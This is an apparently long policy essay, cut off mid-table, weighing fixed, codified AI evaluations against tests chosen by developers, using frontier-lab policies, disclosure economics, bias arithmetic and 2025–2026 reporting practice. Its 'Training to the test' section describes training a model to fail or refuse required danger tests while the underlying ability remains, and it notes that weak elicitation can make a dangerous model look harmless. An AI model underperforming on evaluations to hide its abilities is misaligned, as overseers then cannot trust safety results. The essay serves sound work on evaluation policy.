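# The case for codified AI evaluations over evaluations chosen by developers

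## What is in dispute between fixed and developer-chosen evaluations

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do or what people can make it do, along with the interpretation of the result. Companies that build large models run evaluations before each release. Some measure useful skills, such as programming or mathematics, and others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. The company then publishes results in a model report, a document on testing and safety released with the model (most developers call it a system card or a model card). Many developers also keep a safety framework, a standing document that says which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold.

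Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one such framework. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as voluntary. The policy's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar documents by July 2025, according to Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Judging by a template from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, such documents usually cover safeguards, standards for running evaluations, monitoring after release, and what goes into a model report and when to update it.

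Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an attacker break into computer systems. Its staff collect forty programs with known security flaws and count how many the model manages to exploit. They must choose whether to test the version the public will get, which has learned to refuse such requests, or a version without the refusals. They also choose the harness (also called a scaffold), which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They decide how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets, and whether one success in ten attempts counts as a success. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and attempts, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The staff must also decide which score would be alarming, and the company decides whether to publish the result. A protocol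 is a written procedure that settles these choices: the tasks, settings, number of attempts, scoring and what the tester must report.

An evaluation is developer-chosen when the company that built the model chooses the test, the settings and which results to publish. Most of these choices have several defensible answers, but the company has a product to launch and can often see or guess which answer gives the more favorable result. An evaluation is codified when a law, a standard or a shared rule that binds several developers fixes some or all of its content in advance. A company under a codified rule can still run further tests of its own.

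### Five things a rule can fix

A rule can fix some or all of five parts of an evaluation and leave any others open. People who argue about fixed tests often have different parts in mind.

| What the rule fixes | Example of such a rule | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers | Every covered developer tests for help with biological weapons | New dangers appear and old ones lose urgency |
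| The test | Every developer runs the same forty hacking tasks | Models reach the top of the scale, or meet the tasks in training |
| The settings | Ten attempts per task, with a stated set of tools | New tools let models do more than the settings reveal |
| The reporting | Publish every result on a listed danger, with its settings | Slowly, since the duty applies to whichever test is in use |
| The tester | A licensed outside body runs the test | Slowly on paper, though the body's skill can fall behind |

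A required test ossifies when it stays in place after better ones exist, or after it has stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. Ossification threatens the test itself most, because its tasks are made with particular models in mind. Once most models score near the top, a point evaluators call saturation, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Test settings become outdated almost as fast. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. People had assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out such projects, which was true until someone wrote the software. A 2022 protocol that tested the model alone would have kept producing the same reassuring result after such software had made it wrong.

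Anthropic's own lists suggest that a list of dangers lasts only somewhat longer than a test. In July 2025, Anthropic wanted developers to cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, plus harms from models acting autonomously against their makers' intentions. Eleven months later, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) named biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It dropped chemical, radiological and nuclear harms. A statute that copied the 2025 list would have missed offensive cyber operations, the most visible danger by mid-2026. Still, two of the 2025 entries survived in substance, and adding an entry to a list is easier than building a new test.

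A duty to report results hardly goes out of date, because it does not depend on the content of any test. A rule such as "Publish every result, with the number of attempts" works as well for a test invented next year as for one from 2023. Rules about who does the testing also last, although licensed testers can lose touch with the technology or grow close to the companies they examine.

### The case for codification

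The case rests on three claims. The first concerns selective reporting, which means publishing some tests or results and omitting others because of what they show. A company that runs twenty tests and publishes only the twelve flattering ones misleads its readers even if everything it publishes is true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to conceding the point in September 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Setting publication requirements before the results are known takes that choice away from the developer.

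Fixed evaluations also make it easier to compare models. If one developer gives its model ten attempts at each task and a rival gives one, the two scores do not show which model is better at hacking. A government that wants to restrict the more dangerous model, or a customer who wants to buy the safer one, needs both models tested on the same tasks under the same settings.

Another point in dispute is the floor, a minimum of testing and disclosure that every covered developer must meet. Voluntary practice can be excellent at four companies and absent at a fifth, and the fifth may be the one that causes harm. Amodei argued in a November 2026 essay that even if most frontier companies behave safely, the defection of one is enough to endanger the public, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

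The case for codification also depends on outdated fixed tests doing less harm than developers' freedom to choose their own. If they do more, codification could be a mistake even if all three claims are true. The main reason to believe they do less is that tests tend to become outdated in public. When every model scores 95%, anyone who reads the scores can see that the test is outdated, whereas readers can't correct for a result they don't know a company left out. A required minimum also doesn't stop a developer from running a better test alongside the old one.

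Neither reason is decisive. A test can keep separating models long after it has stopped tracking the danger, and nobody will see this from the scores. Staff have little time in the weeks before a launch, so time spent on an obsolete required test leaves less for a better one. Passing an official test also reassures people more than a company's own claim does, which is useful while the test is good and dangerous afterwards. The weighing claim compares the size of two harms, and only cases in which people fixed the tests or let developers choose them can show which is larger.

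### The objection from speed

Anthropic took the contrary view in a July 2025 statement, arguing that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because the technology changes so quickly that evaluation methods become outdated within months.

The argument is stronger when that figure is compared with the speed of legislation. Dario Amodei observed in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. If a testing method lasts months and a statute takes years, the test is obsolete on the day the law takes effect, and replacing it takes about as long as enacting it did. Amodei also wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in dangerous ways, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Rules written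 then ran a high risk of creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important sources of danger. On this view, having everybody look in the wrong place is worse than wasting money on useless paperwork.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in staying free to choose, and the July 2025 statement names no method that had gone out of date. But Manheim and co-authors, none of whom lists an AI developer as an affiliation, had criticized static standards more than a year earlier and in more detail. They give four reasons. First, systems change after a standard is written. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a stronger underlying model, then gained the ability to read and make images. Second, larger models acquire abilities that nobody forecast. Third, people find new ways to use and misuse a model, or build it into other systems. Fourth, related technology improves,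 so a programming model with no bearing on bioterrorism today may become relevant to it when biological design software gets better. In September 2026, Krywko's news article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reported that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

These are good reasons to distrust a fixed list of tasks, but weaker reasons to trust the developer. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-3.5, which were very flexible and included continuous monitoring, gave no sign that people would turn the model into an agent. A company that chooses its own tests can update them, but it may not know what to look for, and it may use the freedom for other purposes.

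The objection is also narrower than its wording suggests, because Anthropic asked for a good deal of codification in the same July 2025 statement. It wanted the law to require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card summarising tests and results, and to certify that they follow the framework. Developers that lied about their compliance would be legally liable. Anthropic favoured a legal duty partly because companies could not later withdraw disclosures that were then voluntary, which is almost exactly the argument for a floor. It also asked for minimum standards, provided they began light and flexible and changed as a consensus on good practice emerged.

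In 2025 Anthropic already accepted a rule on reporting and, in outline, one on dangers, but it resisted rules that would fix the test and the settings. That position is coherent, but it gives up comparison. Making reporting less selective mainly requires a rule on reporting, and setting a minimum standard requires a list of dangers and some minimum of effort. Comparison requires identical tests and settings, which are the parts of an evaluation that go out of date fastest, so the speed objection is strongest against the rules that comparison needs.

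### What Anthropic and Amodei asked for in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more from government. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its short summary of the new framework, declared that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic had already backed outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024), but it now wanted a law to require such testing. It lists METR and the British and American government institutes for AI testing among the bodies that have examined its models by agreement.

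The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It covers some of the five things that a rule can fix more fully than others. It fixes the dangers in the list of four, which Anthropic expects to need adjusting. It also fixes much of the reporting, requiring a safety framework, a system card for each materially more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. One clause addresses selective reporting by requiring that a reader of the public report be able to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. This standard covers what readers can conclude from the report, so it has no list of required contents that could become outdated, but an outsider can check it only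 with help from someone who has seen the undisclosed information.

Under the framework, "self-assessment is not enough", and each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review of the developer's reasoning. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

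The framework doesn't name any tests or specify a number of attempts or level of elicitation. Developers would still run their own evaluations, and would describe in their safety frameworks which ones they performed and which standards they relied on. The standards that Anthropic wants government to develop and publish are for evaluators.

Amodei's essay of the same month comes a little closer. It compared AI models to aircraft and, following the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, called for mandatory testing in the four risk areas by a government agency or by private bodies that evaluate models "according to certain standards". Those standards might one day contain fixed tests, but the essay lists none. It explains the change of position by saying that the dangers had become definite enough to legislate about, and does not claim that tests had become more durable. If anything,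 tests have since become less durable. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and faster progress makes tests obsolete sooner. That essay did ask companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards, but it also didn't say what a common test would be.

Amodei's November proposal would give government stronger powers but leaves the same gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower progress across the industry. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out "rigorous" and "mandatory" testing (quoted in Stanton). Government could block a release, or even training inside the company,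 if the risk was unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this point and quotes Amodei's wish that a federal law be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic and Amodei therefore changed their view on mandatory testing and who should do it. The 2026 documents do not withdraw the 2025 claim that fixed methods go out of date within months.

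Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants government to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety and security. Such thresholds can't be applied consistently without an agreed way to measure whether a model has reached them. If each developer chooses its own measure, the company with the strictest tests will reach the threshold first, and a careless one may never reach it. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, set its limits by harm instead. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Somebody would still have to choose the test that predicts those harms. OpenAI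 went further towards a shared measure. On the day of Amodei's November essay, its leaders proposed limits tied to successive capability thresholds, and Deutscher notes that they singled out perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as an important tool for monitoring.

### Positions in between

Several proposals are meant to provide the benefits of a common rule without writing a list of tasks into law. They differ in which part of the evaluation they keep fixed.

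The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who does the testing, objecting that safety claims about AI rest either on companies' own evaluations or on outside firms that the companies select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them through a fee that companies opt into, and assign them to audits, so that developers don't choose their own auditors. The memo prefers private auditors under public oversight partly because it interprets recent Supreme Court decisions as having left federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. The clearinghouse would do a lot to prevent lenient audits but less to make results comparable, since two accredited auditors could still test two models in different ways. It would also need more than an optional fee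 to reach developers that prefer to stay out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses part of that weakness with "AI Assurance Levels", which standardise what different audits can and cannot establish. The lowest level is a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the next is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With these levels, readers could at least tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, even if the two used different tests.

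A narrower proposal would standardize the settings used to produce the scores that companies publish at launch. Third parties, ideally separate non-profits for fields such as coding, biosecurity and cybersecurity, would run all release evaluations with one standard method. A developer would hand over a near-final version of the model at least a week before release and say which evaluations it wanted. The tester would commit in advance to publishing the results at launch. Developers train models to work well with particular tools, so a uniform harness can understate what a model can do. The tester would therefore run both the standard setup and the company's own, and publish both scores. This would make scores comparable and stop a company from dropping a result after seeing it. But the developer would still choose which tests to enter, so a company that expected a bad score could skip that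 test.

The most ambitious of the middle positions, from Manheim and colleagues, fixes none of the five directly. It fixes the authority to decide what counts as an adequate audit and lets the content of the standards change. They argue that writing audit standards for AI is not only insufficient but harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and nobody follows them. They would instead set up an audit standards board, a permanent body that develops methods and keeps revising them, modelled on the boards that write accounting rules and the agencies that oversee medicines and nuclear power. The board's standards would cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as the finished model, since some faults, such as tampered training data, may not show in the model itself.

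A board of this kind answers the objection about speed only if it revises its standards as fast as the technology changes. If Anthropic's figure of months is right, a committee that revises its standards every three years would be little better than a statute. Quarterly revisions would make scores harder to compare from year to year, because the tests would differ, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for an easier test. Manheim and co-authors cite the capture of drug regulation as a warning about such lobbying.

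## How choosing tests biases a report and how a fixed test ages

A standards board has to revise its tests often enough that outdated tests cause less error than letting developers choose their own would. The necessary frequency depends on how much error developers' choices add and how fast a fixed test loses accuracy. Simple models give rough estimates of both.

### The best of ten tests

Suppose a model's true hacking skill is 50 on a scale of 100, and ten equally defensible tests each measure it with some error. One has slightly easy tasks, and another uses a programming language the model knows well. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 46 and 54. A developer that picks one test before seeing any results will report a score of 50 on average.

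A developer might have ten reasonable tests to choose from, with its model's scores varying independently along a bell curve that has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. If it runs all ten and publishes the highest score, it will report about 56, because the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 6 points, above the mean. If it wants the model to look harmless, it can publish the lowest score, about 44. Both scores are genuine results. The bias can also arise without bad faith, because staff who see a surprisingly alarming score will naturally look for faults in that test and have less reason to check the other nine.

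A six-point difference matters most near a threshold. Suppose the company's safety framework requires stronger protections at a score of 55, and the model's true skill is 58. A single test picked in advance would wrongly clear the model 23% of the time. If the company can choose from ten results, the chance that at least one falls below 55 is 92%.

Real tests share some of their error, which weakens the effect of selection because the developer can exploit only the error specific to each test. If all ten tests use the same weak harness, they all understate the model's ability, whichever one the developer picks. When the errors of every pair of tests have correlation ρ, the bias is √(1−ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true one on average, in points.

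| Tests run | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The correlation here is between the tests' errors on one model. Scores also correlate across models because a strong model does well on most tests, but that correlation doesn't limit how much a developer gains by choosing the tests.

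Publishing the best of fifty tests instead of the best of ten adds less than 3 points of bias, so most of the bias comes from the first few tests. Publishing more of the results reduces it a good deal. With ten independent tests, the average of the best three is too high by 4.3 points, and the average of the best five by 3.0 points. If every developer published the best of ten, the bias would roughly cancel when readers compared models. But if one company publishes the best of twenty and another the best of two, two equal models look 5 points apart. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many tests each company chose from, but developers don't have to publish that.

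### The case for leaving it to sceptical readers

Economists have a good argument that a ban on lying is the only rule needed here. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague or silent about it, but cannot lie. If a box has no label, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best by printing the exact number.

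The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose several developers have tested whether their models help with making biological weapons. The one with the most reassuring result publishes it. Readers assume that the others did worse, so the developer with the next-best result gains by publishing too, and so on until only the developer with the worst result is silent and everybody knows its result is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It is the best theoretical defence of letting developers choose their tests, because they could use the newest methods and readers would still learn the truth. Grossman asked whether a law that compels disclosure adds anything to a law against fraud. In his model it adds nothing, even when there is only one seller.

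The result holds only under strong conditions: disclosure must cost almost nothing, outsiders must be able to check what is disclosed, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has a known number of facts about a product. He noted that because the buyer knows this number, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outsider can't verify the same statement from an AI developer without access to its records.

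Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, up to that limit. A rational buyer allows for this, so the selection doesn't fool him, though he learns less than he would from the full set. This assumes the buyer knows how many facts the salesman had to choose from. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer doesn't know this, but didn't explore it.

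### What silence means when nobody knows which tests were run

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One answer is that shareholders can't tell whether managers have any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

Developers with poor results benefit from staying silent when readers can't tell whether they ran the test. Suppose results on a safety test are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (alarming) and 100 (reassuring), and readers believe that half of all developers have run it. In equilibrium, readers treat silence as a score of about 41, so developers that scored higher publish and those that scored lower stay silent. The silent group averages about 41 because it combines developers that never ran the test, whose models would average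 50, with developers hiding results that average about 21.

If readers believe that 90% of developers have run the test, they treat silence as a score of 24. At 99% they treat it as a 9, so even a little doubt lets developers hide the most alarming results. Unravelling finishes only at 100%. The readers in this example are perfectly rational and their estimates are right on average, but they are badly wrong about the individual models that matter most and unfair to developers that never ran the test.

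Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. For AI, this suggests requiring developers to list every test they ran, even without the scores, which is a much lighter rule than a fixed test. Readers could then tell a bad result that was withheld from a test that was never run. The list would have to include repeated runs of one test under different settings, because developers can select among those too.

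### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on readers assuming the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In a simple game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. People who read model reports seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer left out.

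That game was about silence, but a developer with many results seldom needs to be silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the ten-test example, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of them. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more for higher estimates, regardless of the urn's actual colour.

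The experimenters varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender had (the same number, ten, or fifty). Each student played thirty rounds of one version, and the analysis uses the last fifteen.

Senders with a single ball withheld it about a third of the time. Those with ten or fifty balls almost always showed one, usually a good one. On a scale where an A counts as 4 and a D or a withheld ball counts as 1, the average rose from 2.3 when senders had one ball to 3.6 when they had ten.

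Receivers partly understood this. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had drawn only that ball, and at 64% if the sender had drawn fifty. If every sender showed the best ball, an A out of fifty would be almost no evidence of a red urn, since even the yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time. Some senders declined to mislead, so the A was still some evidence, but receivers' guesses were about 10 points too high on average when senders showed one ball out of fifty, compared with 7 points when there was nothing to select from. With three balls shown, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth was 0.59 when senders had only three balls and 0.15 when they had fifty.

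The participants were students playing for about $30, and a government agency with expert staff may do better. But the students had advantages that readers of model reports lack. They knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn and how each urn was made up, and they saw every ball after each round. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, found that senders disclosed more unfavorable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of an attribute left out. Receivers did not become more suspicious. Readers may therefore fail to question a developer that publishes its cyber results and omits its biological ones.

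Farina and colleagues' discussion of policy offers only mixed support for fixed tests. Requiring senders to show a set number of results does little when they have many to choose from, because they show that many anyway. Raising the number always helps in their theory. Specifying which items senders must disclose has mixed effects, because it narrows the evidence they can draw on. When senders showed three balls, their choices carried more information if they had ten to choose from than if they had only three, because a sender who searches ten balls and can still show only Bs and Cs reveals a lot about the urn.

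When developers have a great many results to pick from and readers don't know how many, requiring a named test is clearly better than letting developers choose. If developers have only a few good tests and readers know about all of them, free choice may be more informative. Requiring more results is the safer of the two rules, as long as readers can take them in.

### How long a fixed test stays better

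A fixed test removes the bias that comes from developers choosing their own tests, but it becomes less accurate as models, tools and dangers change. Suppose that bias adds b points of error, and the fixed test's error grows by d points a month. After t months the fixed test is off by d × t points, so it is more accurate than the developer's choice until t reaches b/d. After that, the developer's choice is more accurate unless someone has renewed the test.

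As an illustration, if choosing tests biases the result by 6 points (b), as in the ten-test example, and a fixed test loses 1 point a month (d), the fixed test is better for six months. It stays better for a year if d is half a point a month, and for three months if d is 2 points a month. If the ten tests have errors with correlation 0.8, b falls to 2.8 points, and a fixed test that loses 1 point a month stays better for less than three months.

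This weakens the case for writing specific tasks into a statute. If a legislature can replace a test only once every three years, the test would have to lose less than 0.17 points a month to remain better than tests chosen by developers for the whole period. That looks implausible if Anthropic is even roughly right that methods go out of date within months. If a board revised the tests twice a year, they could lose up to 1 point a month and still meet that standard.

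The b/d rule ensures that the fixed test is never the worse choice, but someone who cares about the average error over time can wait twice as long to renew it. A test that loses 1 point a month and is renewed yearly is off by 6 points on average, the same error as letting developers choose the test, but a model released just before the renewal gets a result that is nearly 12 points off. The rule also assumes that developers keep their own tests perfectly fresh. If those tests lose e points a month, the fixed test stays better for b/(d−e) months, which is a year when b = 6, d = 1 and e = 0.5.

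### Errors that readers can see and errors they cannot

An error from selection can do more harm than an error of the same number of points from age. An old test that understates every model by 6 points leaves the models in the right order, but the order can change if one developer selects its tests and another doesn't. A fixed test can therefore stay useful for comparing models well past b/d months, though it eventually saturates and can no longer rank them.

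Outsiders can observe that kind of ageing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) from 2019 to 2025, and found that scores passed 90% at different times on different benchmarks. It tracks saturation by the spread of scores among models from the same period, which falls towards zero as a benchmark saturates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) used leaderboard data to build an index of saturation that allows for uncertainty in the scores, and applied it to 60 widely used benchmarks, but no such index exists for results that developers never published. A board could use the measures in these papers to decide when to replace each test, which would suit tests with different lifespans better than a single renewal date.

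Saturation is also a fairly harmless way for a danger test to age. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* points out that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task can count as solved. If every model scores 95% on a valid test of hacking, the regulator has clear and alarming evidence that they can all hack.

The opposite failure, in which scores stay low while the danger grows, is more serious. A test with last year's harness may give a model 30 points when attackers with this year's tools could get 60. Because the scores are still spread out, an index of saturation would not detect the problem. The official results would give false assurance about every model on the market at once. When developers choose their own tests, the errors vary between companies, so they are less likely to mislead a government about the whole industry in the same direction. To catch a stale test, someone has to keep attacking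 the models with newer methods between revisions and compare the results.

### Training to the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer that knows the required tasks can train its model on them or on close imitations. On a test of useful skill, this raises the score more than the skill. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score and can train the model to refuse or fail the kinds of task it contains while similar abilities remain.

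Training to the test adds an error to the formula from the first day. If that error is g points, the fixed test stays better for only (b−g)/d months. With b at 6, d at 1 and g at 3, that period falls from six months to three. If g is as large as b, the fixed test is never better. The error also differs between developers and is hard for outsiders to see, so the fixed test loses part of the advantage of having shared, visible errors.

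A company that picks its own tests can also train for them, but developers have more reason to train for a codified test, because customers and officials look at every developer's score on it. The usual remedy is to keep the tasks secret, or to fix only the rules for writing tasks and have an outside tester write new ones for each model. Either remedy lowers g, and new tasks can also lower d if the tester keeps them up to date. Both require a tester that the developers don't control, and secret tasks are harder for outside researchers to check for faults.

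### When the floor becomes a ceiling

A developer may run only the required tests, sometimes for lack of time. If a team has 100 working days before a launch and the required tests take 60, a better test that needs 50 will not fit. Incentives can have the same effect. A company that has passed the official test has little to gain from a further test that might produce an alarming result, or even evidence for a later lawsuit. When this happens, the requirement makes testing worse at the most careful companies, though it improves testing at careless ones.

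How much harm this does depends on what those companies would have done without the rule. If a careful developer's extra tests would have caught a danger that the required test misses, losing them could outweigh the rule's benefits elsewhere. Little is lost if the developer would mainly have used them to report results selectively.

*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who decides what to tell investors. It finds that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to the common intuition that it replaces such disclosure. Similarly, a required score might lead a careful AI developer to publish more if the score made it look no better than its rivals. However, the model is about share prices and doesn't account for a testing team's limited time. A floor consisting mainly of reporting duties and a few short tests would leave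 more of that time free, while a long list of compulsory tasks would use it up and give the board more tests to renew.

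## What developers reported about their models in 2025 and 2026

Selective reporting misleads readers most when a developer has many tests to choose from and nobody outside the company knows how many it ran, as was the case with launch announcements in 2025. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks across eleven developers' announcements of 139 model releases that year. Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one release.

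### Benchmarks in launch announcements

The researchers chose developers whose models did well on a public leaderboard and appeared in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each release, the researchers read the main announcement, usually a press release or blog post, and recorded the benchmarks by hand. They grouped variants of a benchmark under one name unless the test itself differed, so that alternative names wouldn't inflate the count. Twenty-seven of the 139 releases mentioned no benchmarks.

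Even the most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half (46.8%) of the announcements analysed. It is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about one time in five.

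The two headline percentages somewhat overstate how hard comparison is. They count each benchmark once, so an obscure test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025. The study also covers models that generate images, audio and video, and some of the tests used only once probably suit only one such product. Among benchmarks used for closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, 23.7% appeared in only one release.

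Developers also disagreed about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. More than half of these dated from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

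Letting developers choose their own benchmarks kept the benchmarks fairly new. About 72% of those used in 2025 were no more than three years old, and 28% had come out that same year. A statute could hardly have matched this. But developers also kept using tests with known faults. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. It found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only ones. More than 60% of the mentions of this test in the 2025 announcements came after that review. Even without a law requiring it, a well-known test can stay in use because customers recognise it and rivals report it.

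The study's main limit is that it covers announcements but not model reports. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, resistance to attack or other safety problems, and the researchers note that developers usually put such results in model reports. The study therefore shows how companies advertise their models' skills, but not whether they tested for dangers. The researchers also couldn't see results that companies left out. They think it unlikely that the announcements reflect every test developers run internally, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more there are. Without that number, readers can't apply the kind of correction that worked in the example of the ten hacking tests.

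### Models released before their reports

A model report is most useful on the day of release, when customers and officials are deciding what to do about the model. In 2025, several reports came out after their models did. Google released a public "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without a report. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't published a model card. The card came three weeks after the public release, and Fortune quoted a governance expert who called it "meager". Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model.

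Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any account of safety testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to be transparent about risk assessments. By December 2025 xAI had published documentation for the later Grok 4.1, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) included that documentation in its review of developers' documents.

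Gaps in reporting are harder to notice when a company publishes results for one version of a model and releases a stronger version alongside it. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a blog post, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and offensive cyber operations. According to the post, there was no known safety evaluation of Pro, and OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro. OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish, but readers had results only for the weaker version, from which they could learn little about the limits of Pro's capabilities.

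The reports that developers do publish also tend to cover safety least. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

### What the STREAM standard requires

Readers need an agreed list of contents to judge whether a model report contains enough information to interpret a dangerous-capability test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a list of 28 items in six groups for benchmarks that test whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, 23 in all, commented on the list as it was being drafted.

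| Group | What the report must state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 items) | The ability the test measures, and the kind of attacker and weapon concerned; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question with its answer | A score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know which score would be alarming |
| Construction and grading (9 items) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. If people graded the answers: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. If a model did: which model, with what instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades | Multiple-choice questions can be easier than open ones, and a poor answer key distorts every score |
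| Elicitation (3 items) | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools, harness and attempts | A model that refuses to answer scores low even if it knows the answers |
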